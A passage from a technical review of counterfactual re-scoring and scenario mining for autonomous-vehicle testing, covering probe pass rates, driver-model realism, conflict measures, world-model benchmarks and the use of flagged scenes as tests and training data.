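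Between 56% and 74% of scenarios therefore pass, partly because a sweep gives each scenario many chances to pass. A typical Waymo scenario in the sample has about 31 pairs of the ego vehicle and another vehicle, which makes 62 altered scores. If each score had an independent 2% chance of passing, 71% of scenarios would pass. For only 5% to pass, each score's chance would have to be about 1 in 1,200. Real scores within a scenario are not independent, but the calculation shows how a rare effect can flag most of a corpus.

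At these rates, a yes-or-no flag can't narrow the selection enough. Someone limited to 250 Waymo scenes would have at least 3,500 candidates, and choosing among them at random would be only slightly better than choosing at random from the whole sample. The size of the score change can be used to rank the candidates, and it also shows that some scenes passed with only a small change. In nuPlan, more than half of the scenarios passed, but their scores after probing stayed close to the originals. In Waymo, many scores rose well above the originals, and in one example the probe raised a pair's score by 10.5.

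Raising the threshold until the right number of scenes remains is the same as ranking scenes by size and keeping the top ones. A developer should rank each dataset separately, because a pooled ranking would consist mostly of Waymo scenes. Size still ranks case A above case B, which is more demanding, so a developer can use it to choose scenes for review but not to judge which of them are most serious.

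Navarro and colleagues suggest that the ego vehicle's rate is higher in Waymo because vehicle traffic is denser there. The length of the replaced path could also explain the difference. That path lasts eight seconds in Waymo, six in Argoverse and less than six in nuPlan, and a longer path allows more time to reach another road user. Cutting every scenario to the same length and rerunning the prober would test this.

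The percentages for the two kinds of road user are also not independent. The prober keeps only the largest change in each scenario, so if altering either the ego vehicle or a cyclist would pass the threshold, the scenario counts under just one of them. The ego vehicle's 34.4% in Waymo is therefore a minimum. A developer who mainly wants to know where their own vehicle's failure to react would matter should record that vehicle's largest change separately.

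### EgoSafeShift

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* includes a test called EgoSafeShift, which adapts SafeShift's score to focus on the ego vehicle. Navarro and colleagues took about 45,000 Waymo scenarios, held out the 15% with the highest scores, and trained five forecasting models on scenes from the rest. Their collision rate is the share of scenarios in which a forecast path comes within 0.25 meters of another road user's recorded path.

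| Model | Collision rate, validation | Collision rate, held out | Rise | Rise in final position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's path only | 0.049 | 0.053 | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| AutoBot | 0.022 | 0.032 | 44.7% | 21.2% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.064 | 0.078 | 20.7% | 8.1% |
| Wayformer | 0.052 | 0.066 | 26.9% | 11.5% |
| MTR | 0.055 | 0.070 | 27.5% | 10.6% |
| **Average** | **0.049** | **0.060** | **25.6%** | **10.9%** |

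The average rise of 25.6% is well outside the range that random splits produced, even though each model had only one training run per split. The simplest model, which uses neither the map nor other traffic, got only slightly worse. The other four worsened more, so the held-out scenes seem to be hard mainly for models that account for other road users.

As with SafeShift, selecting scenes by criteria other than safety did not raise the collision rate. When Navarro and colleagues held out unusual road layouts, the rate fell by an average of 5.4%. It fell by 21.9% in their test on crowded scenes, but deleting the irrelevant road users had left fewer to collide with.

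The collision rate remains an awkward measure of danger because a very inaccurate forecast can avoid a collision by placing the vehicle where there is no other traffic. On the validation scenes, the simplest model's final position was off by 11 meters, compared with 2 to 4 meters for the other four models, yet it collided less often than three of them. AutoBot had the lowest collision rate on both sets. Its rate rose by the largest percentage because it started so low, but the absolute increase was smaller than for the other three models that use traffic.

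The EgoSafeShift result supports selecting scenes with a SafeShift-style safety score, but it also should not be counted as evidence for counterfactual re-scoring, because that score might rest entirely on recorded motion. Navarro and colleagues write that the held-out scenes bring out latent criticality, and that they "re-score" scenarios from the ego vehicle's perspective. But they describe this as a change of focus from the whole scene to the ego vehicle and never state that altered trajectories enter the score. In the related toolkit, probing is an optional part of scoring, and they call their work on it preliminary.

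The 25.6% rise also can't be compared with SafeShift's 127% to judge what probes contribute, because the two studies define a collision differently, hold out different shares of the data, and score scenes from different perspectives. Measuring what the probes add would require two versions of EgoSafeShift on the same 45,000 scenes, one with probes and one without, and several training runs of each model.

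## Checking whether the altered scenario is believable

A score computed from recorded motion can be wrong about how dangerous a scene was. Counterfactual re-scoring introduces other errors because it flags scenes for events that never happened. Other road users may behave unrealistically in the altered scenario, and the recorded driver may have braked for a reason missing from the tracks. Even a plausible collision may differ from those that occur in real traffic.

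### When the others do not respond

Log replay makes unaltered road users drive into things they would have avoided. In the earlier green-light example, the car behind follows its recorded acceleration and hits the ego vehicle, which stays at 2 m/s. If the intelligent driver model (IDM) controls the car behind instead, with a target gap of 2 meters plus 1.5 seconds of travel, the gap shrinks from 8 to about 5 meters and stays there.

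Other contacts still happen when the surrounding agents can react. In cases A and B, a car fails to brake for a stationary queue, and the queued cars have nowhere to go. A follower who ignores a braking leader also usually hits it, since drivers rarely speed up to escape a car behind them.

Altered scenarios are harder to judge when paths cross. Suppose two cars approach a crossing at 10 m/s, both 50 meters away, and in the recording one of them gives way. If that car keeps its speed instead, log replay produces a collision after 5 seconds. The other car would travel 15 meters during its driver's 1.5-second reaction time and another 8.3 meters while braking at 6 m/s², so the driver can avoid the collision by noticing the problem within the first 2.7 seconds. Whether they would notice in time depends on how early drivers normally slow down when they intend to give way.

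When this error occurs, many of the flagged collisions involve an unaltered road user running into the altered one, or happen long after the altered path has diverged from the recorded one. A program can expose the error by storing who struck whom and when, then rerunning the scene with reactive agents. Collisions that disappear in the rerun are worth keeping on a separate list, because a real driver might also have failed to react.

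Log replay can also hide danger. The car behind may have braked in the recording because the ego vehicle did. If the probe removes the ego vehicle's braking, the replayed car behind still slows down and leaves a larger gap than a real driver would have.

### Simulated drivers who are too careful, or not careful enough

Reactive agents can remove real dangers along with the false ones. In Laughter's simulations, for example, the IDM follower with default settings never hit the leader. Li and colleagues argue in *Simulating the Unseen* that driver models miss much of the range of human error even when a simulator varies them at random.

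They add that simulators almost always vary physical conditions independently. Suppose slippery roads, poor visibility and late reactions each occur 5% of the time. If the simulator draws them independently, all three occur together in one run out of 8,000. But if visibility is actually poor half the time when the road is slippery, and late reactions are independent of both, all three should occur together in one run out of 800.

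The two reference driver models in United Nations Regulation 157 err in opposite directions. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that they are meant to identify preventable situations, in which an automated system is expected to avoid a crash. One model uses fixed thresholds for the other car's position and TTC. The other, the "fuzzy" model, projects both cars' paths and brakes in proportion to the risk. The table compares both models with the human drivers in the 38 cut-ins that Olleja and colleagues studied.

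| | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the human | 27 | 10 |
| Median timing compared with the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

With no reaction, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in contact, and the threshold model crashed in three of those 24. In all three crashes, the other car moved sideways quickly, but the model's reaction time is the same however fast that car is moving. The fuzzy model braked more than 2 seconds before the human in five events, and in one event it braked for a car two lanes away.

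Because these were near-crashes, every human driver had avoided a crash, which could make any model look bad. This selection probably explains little of the result, since only three of the 685 events the sample was drawn from were crashes. Olleja and colleagues also excluded distracted drivers, which makes the comparison fairer to models of careful drivers.

A system that outperforms the threshold model could still crash where attentive people don't, and the fuzzy model could class a crash as preventable when no human would have prevented it. A proposed change to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the United Nations body behind the regulation, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, without presuming that any one approach is better. A searcher who uses either model as a probe therefore can't rely on the regulation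 as evidence that the model is realistic.

Some driver models drive far worse than people. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) trained a published driver model on each of 3,279 recorded highway lane changes, then tested it in the same conditions. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of the cases and kept unrealistic safety margins in the rest.

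The agents therefore need their own test. The simplest is to run them on the unaltered recording, where the outcome is known. Agents that crash there will also produce false contacts in altered scenes, and agents that brake long before the recorded drivers did will avoid contacts that real drivers would not. Matching the recorded paths is not enough, because a model can produce human-like paths without responding to anyone, as *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out. A quick way to check whether an agent responds is to place a stationary car in its lane.

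### What the tracks leave out

A recording shows that a driver braked but not why. The driver may have braked for a slower car ahead, a dog that the software didn't track, or a planned turn. If the driver braked for the dog, a car held at constant speed in the altered scenario drives on safely, and the scene is removed from the list even though the danger was real. If the driver braked for the turn, holding the speed constant takes the car into traffic that it would never have met.

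Unexplained braking, with no slower road user ahead and no signal, stop sign or turn in the data, is a sign that the data is missing the cause. A searcher can count these cases and watch the camera footage for a sample of them. If they are common, the tracks are too incomplete for a probe that removes braking.

Even complete tracks don't show whether a driver who braked and did not crash was "safe", and would have been fine anyway, or "normal", and needed to brake. In *New Traffic Conflict Measure Based on a Potential Outcome Model*, Yamada and Kuroki propose a measure built on this distinction, the Counterfactual Based Conflict (CBC):

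**CBC = P(the driver acted and did not crash | the driver is normal).**

A normal driver crashes only by failing to act, so the CBC is the share of normal drivers who acted. A value of 0.99 means 99 of every 100 drivers who needed to act did so. Since nobody can observe which drivers are normal, calculating the CBC requires an assumption.

| Assumption | What the CBC then equals |
|---|---|
| Every driver is normal | The share who acted, which is also the share who did not crash |
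| Whether drivers act is unrelated to what would happen to them | The share who acted |
| No driver is "incompetent", meaning that acting never causes a crash | The share who acted × (benefit of acting among those who acted ÷ benefit among all drivers) |

The benefit is the share of drivers who would avoid a crash if they acted minus the share who would avoid one if they didn't. An experiment that assigned evasive actions at random would satisfy the assumption in the middle row, but ordinary driving doesn't, because people brake when they see danger. The last row requires estimates of both outcomes from another source, such as a simulation.

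Yamada and Kuroki also derive bounds for cases where none of these assumptions holds. If *A* is the share of drivers who acted and did not crash, and *B* is the share who did nothing and crashed, then

A ÷ (A + B) ≤ CBC ≤ 1.

This lower bound requires that safe drivers and "doomed" drivers, who crash whatever they do, be no more likely to act than normal drivers. It also requires that there be at least as many doomed drivers as safe ones.

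### The 100-Car data

Yamada and Kuroki applied the measure to the 100-Car study, which recorded everyday driving in the United States in 2003 and 2004. These are the counts for following drivers in rear-end events.

| | Crash | Near-crash | Milder incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evasive action | 7 | 0 | 29 |
| Evasive action | 8 | 380 | 5,754 |

Of the 6,178 drivers, 99.4% acted and 99.8% did not crash. Yamada and Kuroki consider these percentages close enough to treat every driver as normal. Without that assumption, they get a lower bound of 0.9989. Either way, they conclude that nearly all the drivers who needed to act did so.

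The counts fit these assumptions poorly. Eight drivers crashed after acting and 29 escaped after doing nothing, but neither would happen if every driver were normal. The two shares also differ by about 3.5 standard errors, too much to attribute to chance.

The bound has a similar problem. At most 15 drivers can have been doomed, because only 15 crashed. The 29 who did nothing and escaped were either safe or incompetent. There can be as many doomed drivers as safe ones only if at least 14 of those 29 would have crashed if they had taken evasive action, which is hard to believe. The condition is easier to satisfy if near-crashes also count as a bad outcome, and the lower bound is then 0.9988.

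Yamada and Kuroki also split the evasive actions into braking, steering and accelerating, and the lower bounds fell to one third or less. This drop is little evidence about the drivers, because with three types of action the formula becomes A ÷ (3A + B), which can't exceed one third whatever the data.

The paper also gives bounds for what share of the drivers who acted and did not crash would have crashed if they had not acted. This share is more useful for mining.

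- The **lower bound** is the share of drivers who did not crash, minus the share who would not have crashed if nobody had acted, divided by *A*.
- The **upper bound** is the share who would have crashed if nobody had acted, minus *B*, divided by *A*.

A negative lower bound is set to 0, and an upper bound above 1 is set to 1. In the 38 cut-ins, every driver acted and nobody crashed, so both bounds equal the share that would have crashed without a reaction, which is 24 out of 38, or 63%. The other 14 near-crashes would have ended without contact even if the driver had done nothing. But the count of 24 comes from a simulation in which the other car repeats its recorded path, and it can't be determined from the recordings alone.

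### This scene, or one like it

Shares like these describe what happens across many drivers who speed up in similar scenes, but a searcher who flags a recording is making a claim about what would have happened in that one scene if its driver had sped up.

Suppose a car pulls out of a side street just after the cut, which happens in one of every 50 scenes that look the same up to that point. A program that restarts the simulation at the cut will include the car in about 2% of its runs. A correct answer for this scene would include it in every run, because the car did pull out and its driver would probably have done so whether or not the ego vehicle had just sped up.

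*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* sets out the standard recipe from causal theory for answering the question about a single scene:

1. Use the whole recording, including what came after the cut, to infer the circumstances that produced it.
2. Change the action.
3. Work out what follows under those same circumstances.

Log replay is a crude version of this method. It keeps the car that pulled out, but also keeps responses that would have changed. Reactive agents that start fresh at the cut can respond to the change, but may lose the event that made the scene dangerous. One compromise is to replay actions that didn't depend on the altered road user, such as pulling out or braking for a red light, and switch each of the others to a driver model only when the altered road user gets close enough to affect them.

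### A test of learned simulators

The same problem affects world models, neural networks that generate future camera video from past video and a chosen path for the ego vehicle. Their developers often present this video as counterfactual. In August 2026, *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* introduced a benchmark that tests this claim. A recording of a real drive can't show what would have happened if the ego vehicle had taken a different path, so the benchmark uses CARLA, an open driving simulator that can run the same world several times.

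Each case consists of three runs. In the first, the ego vehicle follows its original path and another car makes an important maneuver, such as pulling out. In the second, which provides the correct answer, the ego vehicle speeds up, slows or stops while the other car repeats its maneuver. The third repeats the ego vehicle's new path without the other car's maneuver. There are 186 cases from 72 starting situations, each with 1.5 seconds of history and one second to predict.

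The score, called the recovered fraction, is 0 for a video that matches the run without the event and 1 for a video that matches the correct answer. At 0.5, the video is equally similar to both. The table shows two world models, first given only the history and the new path, then also given evidence from the original recording.

| Event | Vista | Vista with evidence | DrivingWorld | DrivingWorld with evidence |
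|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car pulls out of a side street (60 cases) | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Car cuts in (45) | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Leader brakes (81) | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| **All cases** | **0.38** | **0.70** | **0.31** | **0.67** |

Without the evidence, both models produced videos closer to the run in which nothing happened. To add it, a program estimates the distance to each point in the recorded video and redraws the scene from the ego vehicle's new position. The world model, which is not retrained, then fills in whatever the camera did not record.

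The improvement is unsurprising, since the program was shown the event it needs to reproduce. The recovered fraction also depends more on whether the right kind of event appears than on whether it is the right event. When the evidence came from a different case with a similar event, the fraction was still 0.62 for Vista and 0.64 for DrivingWorld, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for the right evidence in the same test. A separate measure of image difference more than doubled for both models when the evidence was swapped.

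The models may also do better on real footage, because neither was trained on CARLA's images. The other cars follow fixed scripts, so the benchmark covers only the first second after the change. Over longer periods, the method with added evidence has the same weakness as log replay. For example, a pedestrian keeps walking even if they would have stopped when the ego vehicle slowed.

One way to check a learned simulator used for re-scoring is to give it the recorded action first. If a car that pulled out in the recording doesn't appear in that run, its absence after a changed action can't be attributed to the change. Each action needs several runs, because learned forecasts can be unstable even when nothing relevant changes.

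### Do the invented crashes resemble real ones?

Altered scenarios can each be plausible and still give a distorted picture of crashes overall. Olleja, Bärgman and Lubbe (2022) tested this in *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*, using what amounts to a constant-speed probe. Once the leader's braking reached 1 m/s², they held the follower's speed constant until it hit the leader. They did this with everyday traffic from the highD drone recordings and with near-crashes from a large US study, then compared the results with reconstructed crashes on German highways.

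| | From everyday driving | From near-crashes | Real crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of crashes | 378 | 131 | 134 |
| Initial speed difference of at most 10 km/h | 89% | 75% | 13% |
| Avoided by basic emergency braking | 97% | 91% | 84% |
| Avoided by a system that brakes only when comfortable steering can't help | 89% | 85% | 75% |

Impact speeds were substantially lower in both sets of invented crashes, those made from near-crashes and those made from everyday driving, than in real crashes. In the near-crash set, contact followed the leader's braking about as quickly as in real crashes, but in the everyday-driving set it took much longer. A developer who tested the basic braking system on the everyday-driving set would expect it to miss 3% of crashes, but it misses 16% of the real ones.

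The main reason is that the two sources contain different kinds of conflict. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026) reports that the leader did not brake in more than half of the real crashes. It was stationary or moving slowly, and the follower caught up with it at speed. The method starts from a braking leader, so it can't produce these crashes, and dense traffic contains few situations that could lead to one. An exception is the approach to the end of a traffic jam, as in cases A and B, where contact occurs at 15 and 25 m/s.

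Part of the difference arises because the German database contains reconstructions only of crashes in which someone was injured, which leaves out the mildest ones. The near-crashes also come from US roads of all types, while the real crashes happened on German highways. The highD recordings were also made on German highways, yet they differ from the real crashes even more.

A milder probe would probably widen the gap, because constant speed is close to the worst a driver can do. Olleja cites a study in which a more realistic model of inattention roughly halved the average change in speed at impact. Olleja also reports that a review of crash generation with driver models found almost no studies that checked impact speeds or injury risk against real crashes. Contacts from re-scoring can therefore help rank scenes for review, but their impact speeds are poor estimates of how severe real crashes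 would be.

The altered vehicle also has to be one that could have reached the scene. Olleja gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Switching it on five seconds before a crash tests it in a situation it might never have entered, because it would have slowed the car earlier.

### A checklist

1. Recompute the flagged set with each assumed value at its lowest and highest plausible setting, and note which scenes stay on the list. Report any contact rate as a range, because it can depend heavily on the settings, as it did for the braking-leader score.
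2. Keep assumed reaction times between about 0.75 and 2.5 seconds, and emergency braking between about 6 and 8 m/s² on dry roads. Let the braking build up gradually. The threshold model in Regulation 157 takes 0.6 seconds to reach 7.6 m/s², which costs about as much distance as another 0.3 seconds of reaction time.
3. Run reactive agents on the unaltered recording and drop any scene in which they crash. Then run them on the altered version, and separate the contacts that occur with both log replay and reactive agents from those that occur with only one.
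4. Show people a random sample of altered scenes. Ask whether a real driver might have acted that way and whether the others would have responded as shown. Mix in some unaltered scenes, drawn in the same style, to find out how often reviewers reject traffic that really happened.
5. Where crash records exist for the same type of road and conflict, compare the initial speed difference, the time to contact and the impact speed. Li and colleagues propose a similar test, in which simulations start from the situations that led to real crashes and their outcomes have to match the recorded ones. Check which crashes the records leave out before blaming the probe for a mismatch.

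## Turning flagged scenarios into tests and training data

A flagged set is only a raw list. It contains repeats, and some of its collisions are ones that no driver could have prevented. A developer who wants to test or train a planner with it can take these steps:

1. Remove near-duplicates, so that one kind of event doesn't dominate.
2. Label the type of conflict in each scene.
3. Set aside the cases that nobody could have avoided.
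4. Choose the form of test, such as a simulation in which the planner drives, or a single decision from edited camera images.
5. Keep a random sample of scenes that the scores played no part in choosing, so that it is still possible to estimate overall rates.

It is easiest to draw the random sample before any scoring starts.

### Removing duplicates and labeling conflicts

The number of failures a search finds is a poor measure of how many different problems it has found. The search method in *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) produced an average of 310 simulated collisions per run, but they fell into only 11 types. AV-Fuzzer, an older tool, found a similar number of collisions but only 5 types.

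*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) groups the failures of two simulated highway controllers in two stages. The first stage describes each collision by the relative positions and speeds of the two cars over the last eight time steps, and discards near-duplicates, using a similarity cutoff set from about 100 hand-sorted scenarios. The second stage turns each remaining run into a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and groups sequences that need few edits to match. This reduced about 200 distinct failures per controller to about 12 patterns.

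Two changes would adapt this to recorded traffic. First, a program has to align recordings at a moment other than the collision, such as the first contact in the altered version, because most flagged recordings contain no collision. Second, merging repeated event codes before comparing scenarios would make the order of events matter more than their timing. Dynasto stores one code per time step, so a pause two steps longer counts as two edits, while replacing a cut-in with a cut-out counts as one.

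Crash records are a sensible source of categories for the labels. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes a scheme from the US road safety regulator that sorts crashes by the preceding maneuvers and the layout of the conflict. A developer who uses it can compare the mix of conflict types in the flagged scenarios with the mix in real crashes.

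People should check a sample of any automatic labels. In *Bug2Scenario* (2026), a manual audit of 169 failures from DriveFuzz, a tool that provokes failures by altering simulated scenarios, found 13 with the wrong combination of labels and 19 uncertain cases. Because the pool had 150 red-light violations and only 23 collisions, *Bug2Scenario* oversampled the rare groups, which raised the share of collisions from 14% of the pool to 40% of the 30 cases selected. Oversampling is sensible when the developer can run only a few tests, but undoing it later requires a record of the original group sizes.

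### Setting aside collisions that nobody could avoid

Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, developed a way to identify failures that a better planner would have prevented. They tested a variant of the intelligent driver model at a simulated junction without traffic lights. After each collision, their program goes back 2 seconds, changes how the ego vehicle drives, and resumes the simulation. They chose 2 seconds as a human reaction time. The other cars run their driving policies again instead of repeating their earlier paths.

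The program tries two kinds of alteration.

- The **planner-specific** alteration keeps the planner but changes its settings. An optimizer makes 100 attempts to find a combination of one braking setting and two limits on the planner's field of attention that avoids the collision.
- The **generic** alteration applies if that fails. It replaces the planner with a cautious policy that considers 30 random actions at each step and takes the one with the lowest estimated chance of a later crash.

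Each row of the table covers 15,000 simulations.

| Conflict | Other cars' driving styles | Collisions | Avoidable with other settings | Avoidable only by the cautious policy | No escape found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns across | Varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
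| Car crosses from the side | Varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

Of the 511 collisions, 377 (74%) were avoidable. In one, the planner braked for a car that had stopped at a corner, then accelerated into it because the planner's field of attention was too narrow. A wider field should have prevented that crash but could change how the planner drives elsewhere. In one group of unavoidable collisions, another car left its course and drove at the ego vehicle, so the check also helps remove unrealistic behavior.

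The fixed 2-second rewind suits this simulation, in which the ego vehicle never exceeds 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², so it can just stop in time from top speed. At higher speeds, 2 seconds may be too short. Suppose the drivers in cases A and B never brake for the stationary queue. Two seconds before impact, the car in case A is 30 meters away and needs 18.8 meters to stop at 6 m/s². The car in case B is 50 meters away and needs 52.1 meters, so the check would classify its collision as unavoidable, although braking a tenth of a second earlier would have prevented it. A tester can repeat the check with longer rewinds and record the shortest one that lets the car avoid the collision.

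Nishiyama and colleagues advise against using their method on near misses, because the planner may already have done the right thing. In many of their near misses, the ego vehicle had yielded to a car that turned without slowing down. Flagged recordings raise a similar issue if the probe altered another road user. The collision may then have been unavoidable, so the scene needs to be checked. If the probe altered only the ego vehicle, the recorded path already proves that the collision was avoidable.

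Later work has mostly used simpler rules. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled instant in the last 2 seconds, the ego vehicle had 5 meters of space to the side or enough distance to stop at 6.5 m/s² with 1.5 meters to spare. By this rule, the collision in case B is avoidable by just 0.4 meters. Of the collisions the paper's method generated, the rule classified 39.8% as avoidable when the ego vehicle followed one speed policy and 80.3% when it followed another. Ghazal and colleagues call the rule a heuristic that provides only weak evidence of a correctable fault.

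Other rules depend on what the vehicle could see or who caused the danger. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) requires that both the camera and the laser scanner detected the other road user in at least 90% of the last 60 frames (about 3 seconds). Humeniuk and colleagues discard a collision if the other car cut in or braked at less than a safe distance. Their formula assumes that the automated vehicle reacts in 0.2 seconds, so when both cars travel at 20 m/s, the safe distance is only 9 meters. With a reaction time of one second, it would be 25 meters.

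Avoidability also matters legally, because Regulation 157, the source of the two reference driver models, says that an automated lane-keeping system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) also uses a simulated driver to judge which collisions meet that description, but gives each scenario a probability of collision instead of a yes or no, which seems to suit borderline cases like B better.

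Some newer methods apply the idea before or after testing. According to *XMind* (2026), FREA limits how aggressive simulated traffic can be by estimating where the ego vehicle could still escape, and CF-VLA turns counterfactual outcomes into training corrections.

### Re-running near misses in simulation

Letting the planner control the ego vehicle in simulation tests whether the planner would cope with a slightly worse version of a scene. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, December 2025) introduced Foresee, which automates this test for simulated runs that ended without a failure.

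1. It finds vehicles that came within 10 meters of the ego vehicle and pedestrians who came within 50 meters.
2. It checks whether their paths crossed the ego vehicle's path. If not, it adds small errors to the ego vehicle's speed and rate of turn, and checks whether the two would then have come within 2 meters of each other.
3. It ranks these moments by risk and cuts a clip of 6 or 10 seconds around each of the top ones.
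4. It makes four altered versions of each clip by swapping the nearest road user for a different model or changing the steering of the nearest vehicle.
5. It runs the altered clips, with the driving system free to respond.

The main test ran InterFuser and TransFuser, two driving systems that combine camera images and laser scans, in the CARLA simulator. The table shows the average number of collisions over three repetitions, with 10-second clips and at most four moments per run.

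| How the moments were chosen | InterFuser | TransFuser |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33 | 21 |
| SelfOracle, which looks for unfamiliar camera images | 65 | 23 |
| By proximity alone | 30 | 34 |
| **Foresee** | **94** | **28** |
| Every second of every run | 233 | Not tested |

Across both systems, Foresee exposed 129% more collisions than random choice and 38% more than SelfOracle. Most of the gain came from InterFuser. For TransFuser, the advantage over random choice was very small by the study's measure of effect size. Choosing moments by proximity alone exposed more TransFuser collisions than Foresee did, but it used 384 moments, compared with Foresee's 179.

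For InterFuser, Foresee found 40% as many collisions as an exhaustive search of every second, but in about a tenth of the time, or 14.6 collisions an hour compared with 3.5. Foresee also found failures in runs where DriveFuzz had found none. Over two rounds, it added 31 failures to DriveFuzz's 33 for InterFuser, and 17 to DriveFuzz's 37 for TransFuser.

These figures are collision counts, and a collision does not necessarily reveal a fault in the driving system. Naziri and colleagues describe the alterations as small, but their program draws the new steering angle at random from the whole range that the simulator accepts. About three-quarters of Foresee's collisions in the table were sideways collisions with other vehicles, and when a car suddenly swerves into the one beside it, the collision may be unavoidable. Checking which of these collisions were avoidable would show how many are useful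 to a developer.

Foresee starts from simulated runs, but a developer could rebuild a flagged recording in a simulator and follow the same procedure from the third step on. Zhou (2025) did something similar with real crashes in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*. Zhou took the ranges of speeds, gaps and braking rates from reconstructed crashes in China, put the Apollo driving system in the following car, and had the car ahead follow a preset path. These ranges yielded 60,480 possible tests, so even one type of crash can require a search.

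### Adding a hazard to a real scene

Simulated roads don't look quite like real ones, which matters for planners that work from camera images. The benchmark *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) instead edits a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a collapsed road surface, into real images from nuScenes. Each planner receives the original and edited scenes with the same navigation command and motion history, so any difference in its planned path comes from the edit.

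The benchmark has 3,181 pairs covering 21 kinds of hazard. An AI model screened the scenes and reviewed the edits, and people approved 163 of the 168 accepted pairs that they checked. The recorded driver's path may run straight through the new hazard, so it can't serve as the correct answer. Four measures replace it:

- **Unsafe rate** is the share of edited scenes in which the planned path enters the hazard region.
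- **Clearance compliance** is 0 if the path enters the region. Otherwise it is the path's distance from the hazard divided by the required distance, up to a maximum of 1.
- **Proximity response** is also 0 if the path enters the region. Otherwise it is highest when the path keeps exactly the required distance.
- **Trajectory shift** is the average distance between the paths planned for the original and edited scenes.

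Only the first two measure safety. If the required distance is 1 meter, a path that passes 0.5 meters from the hazard gets a proximity response of 0.67, while a safer path that passes 2 meters away gets 0.5.

| Planner | Unsafe rate | Clearance compliance | Proximity response | Trajectory shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 18.6% | 1.57 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 18.9% | 2.20 m |
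| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 18.0% | 1.68 m |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 13.5% | 1.68 m |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 11.3% | 1.97 m |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 9.8% | 1.40 m |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 1.25 m |

Each of the seven planners drove into the hazard region in more than three-quarters of the scenes. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most in response to the hazard but was no safer than ST-P3. When they did avoid the region, ST-P3 left an average of 96% of the required distance and OmniDrive left only 57%, calculated by dividing clearance compliance by the share of safe paths.

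The unsafe rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often a planner could have succeeded. The listed screening criteria include road layout, free space and visibility, but not whether the car could still stop from its recorded speed. It would also help to measure how often the path planned for the original scene enters the hazard region, since some planners may avoid a hazard only because their original path already missed it.

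Luo, Sun and colleagues note that the benchmark doesn't test closed-loop safety, meaning what happens as the vehicle moves and replans. A planner that fails the benchmark might still brake half a second later, and one that passes might make a mistake later in the drive.

### Training on risky scenes

Stoler and colleagues used their scores to train forecasting models as well as to select test scenes. During training, they penalized errors more heavily for road users with high scores and gave each model the extrapolated score as an input. They also added a collision objective that trains the model to assign the highest confidence to whichever of its forecasts collides least with the recorded paths of other road users.

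On the highest-scoring fifth of scenes, which the models had not seen in training, forecast collisions fell by 14% for MTR and 6% for a second model, A-VRNN. But MTR's average and final position errors both rose by about 20%, the final error from 1.59 to 1.91 meters, while A-VRNN's errors fell.

Removing parts of the remedy shows where MTR's improvement came from.

| Training of MTR | Collisions per 100 forecast paths | Change | Final position error |
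|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.0 | – | 1.59 m |
| Scores only | 10.3 | +3% | 1.61 m |
| Collision objective only | 9.3 | −7% | 1.92 m |
| Both | 8.6 | −14% | 1.91 m |

Using the scores alone did not reduce collisions. The 3% rise is small enough to be chance, since in a later study a smaller version of MTR varied by about that much between random test sets. The scores may help once the model has a collision objective, because the two together did better than the objective alone. Confirming this would take repeated training runs.

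This result is a reason to doubt claims that flagged data makes models safer by itself. Emphasizing risky scenes makes errors in those scenes count more, but if training still rewards only closeness to the recorded path, nothing directly penalizes collisions. The experiment doesn't settle the question, because the highest-scoring scenes were all in the test set. Training emphasized the riskier of the remaining scenes, so the experiment didn't test the effect of adding the riskiest ones. It also measured collisions between forecasts and recorded paths, not crashes by a vehicle that uses the forecasts.

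The gains from training on scenes with high surprise potential don't show whether flagged scenes improve a planner more than random ones would. A fair test would train two planners on the same base data, adding flagged scenes for one and the same number of randomly chosen scenes for the other, then compare them on both flagged and random test scenes. All scenes from one drive should go into either the training set or the test set, because near-duplicates in both would make the planners look better than they are.

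### Why a pass rate is not a crash rate

A planner that fails 10% of flagged scenes would crash in a smaller share of its ordinary drives, because flagged scenes are much harder than ordinary traffic. Forecasting results also depend on which scenes are selected. SafeShift (Stoler et al.) measured 6.1 collisions per 100 of MTR's forecast paths on randomly chosen scenes and 10.0 on the highest-scoring fifth, with a separately trained model for each.

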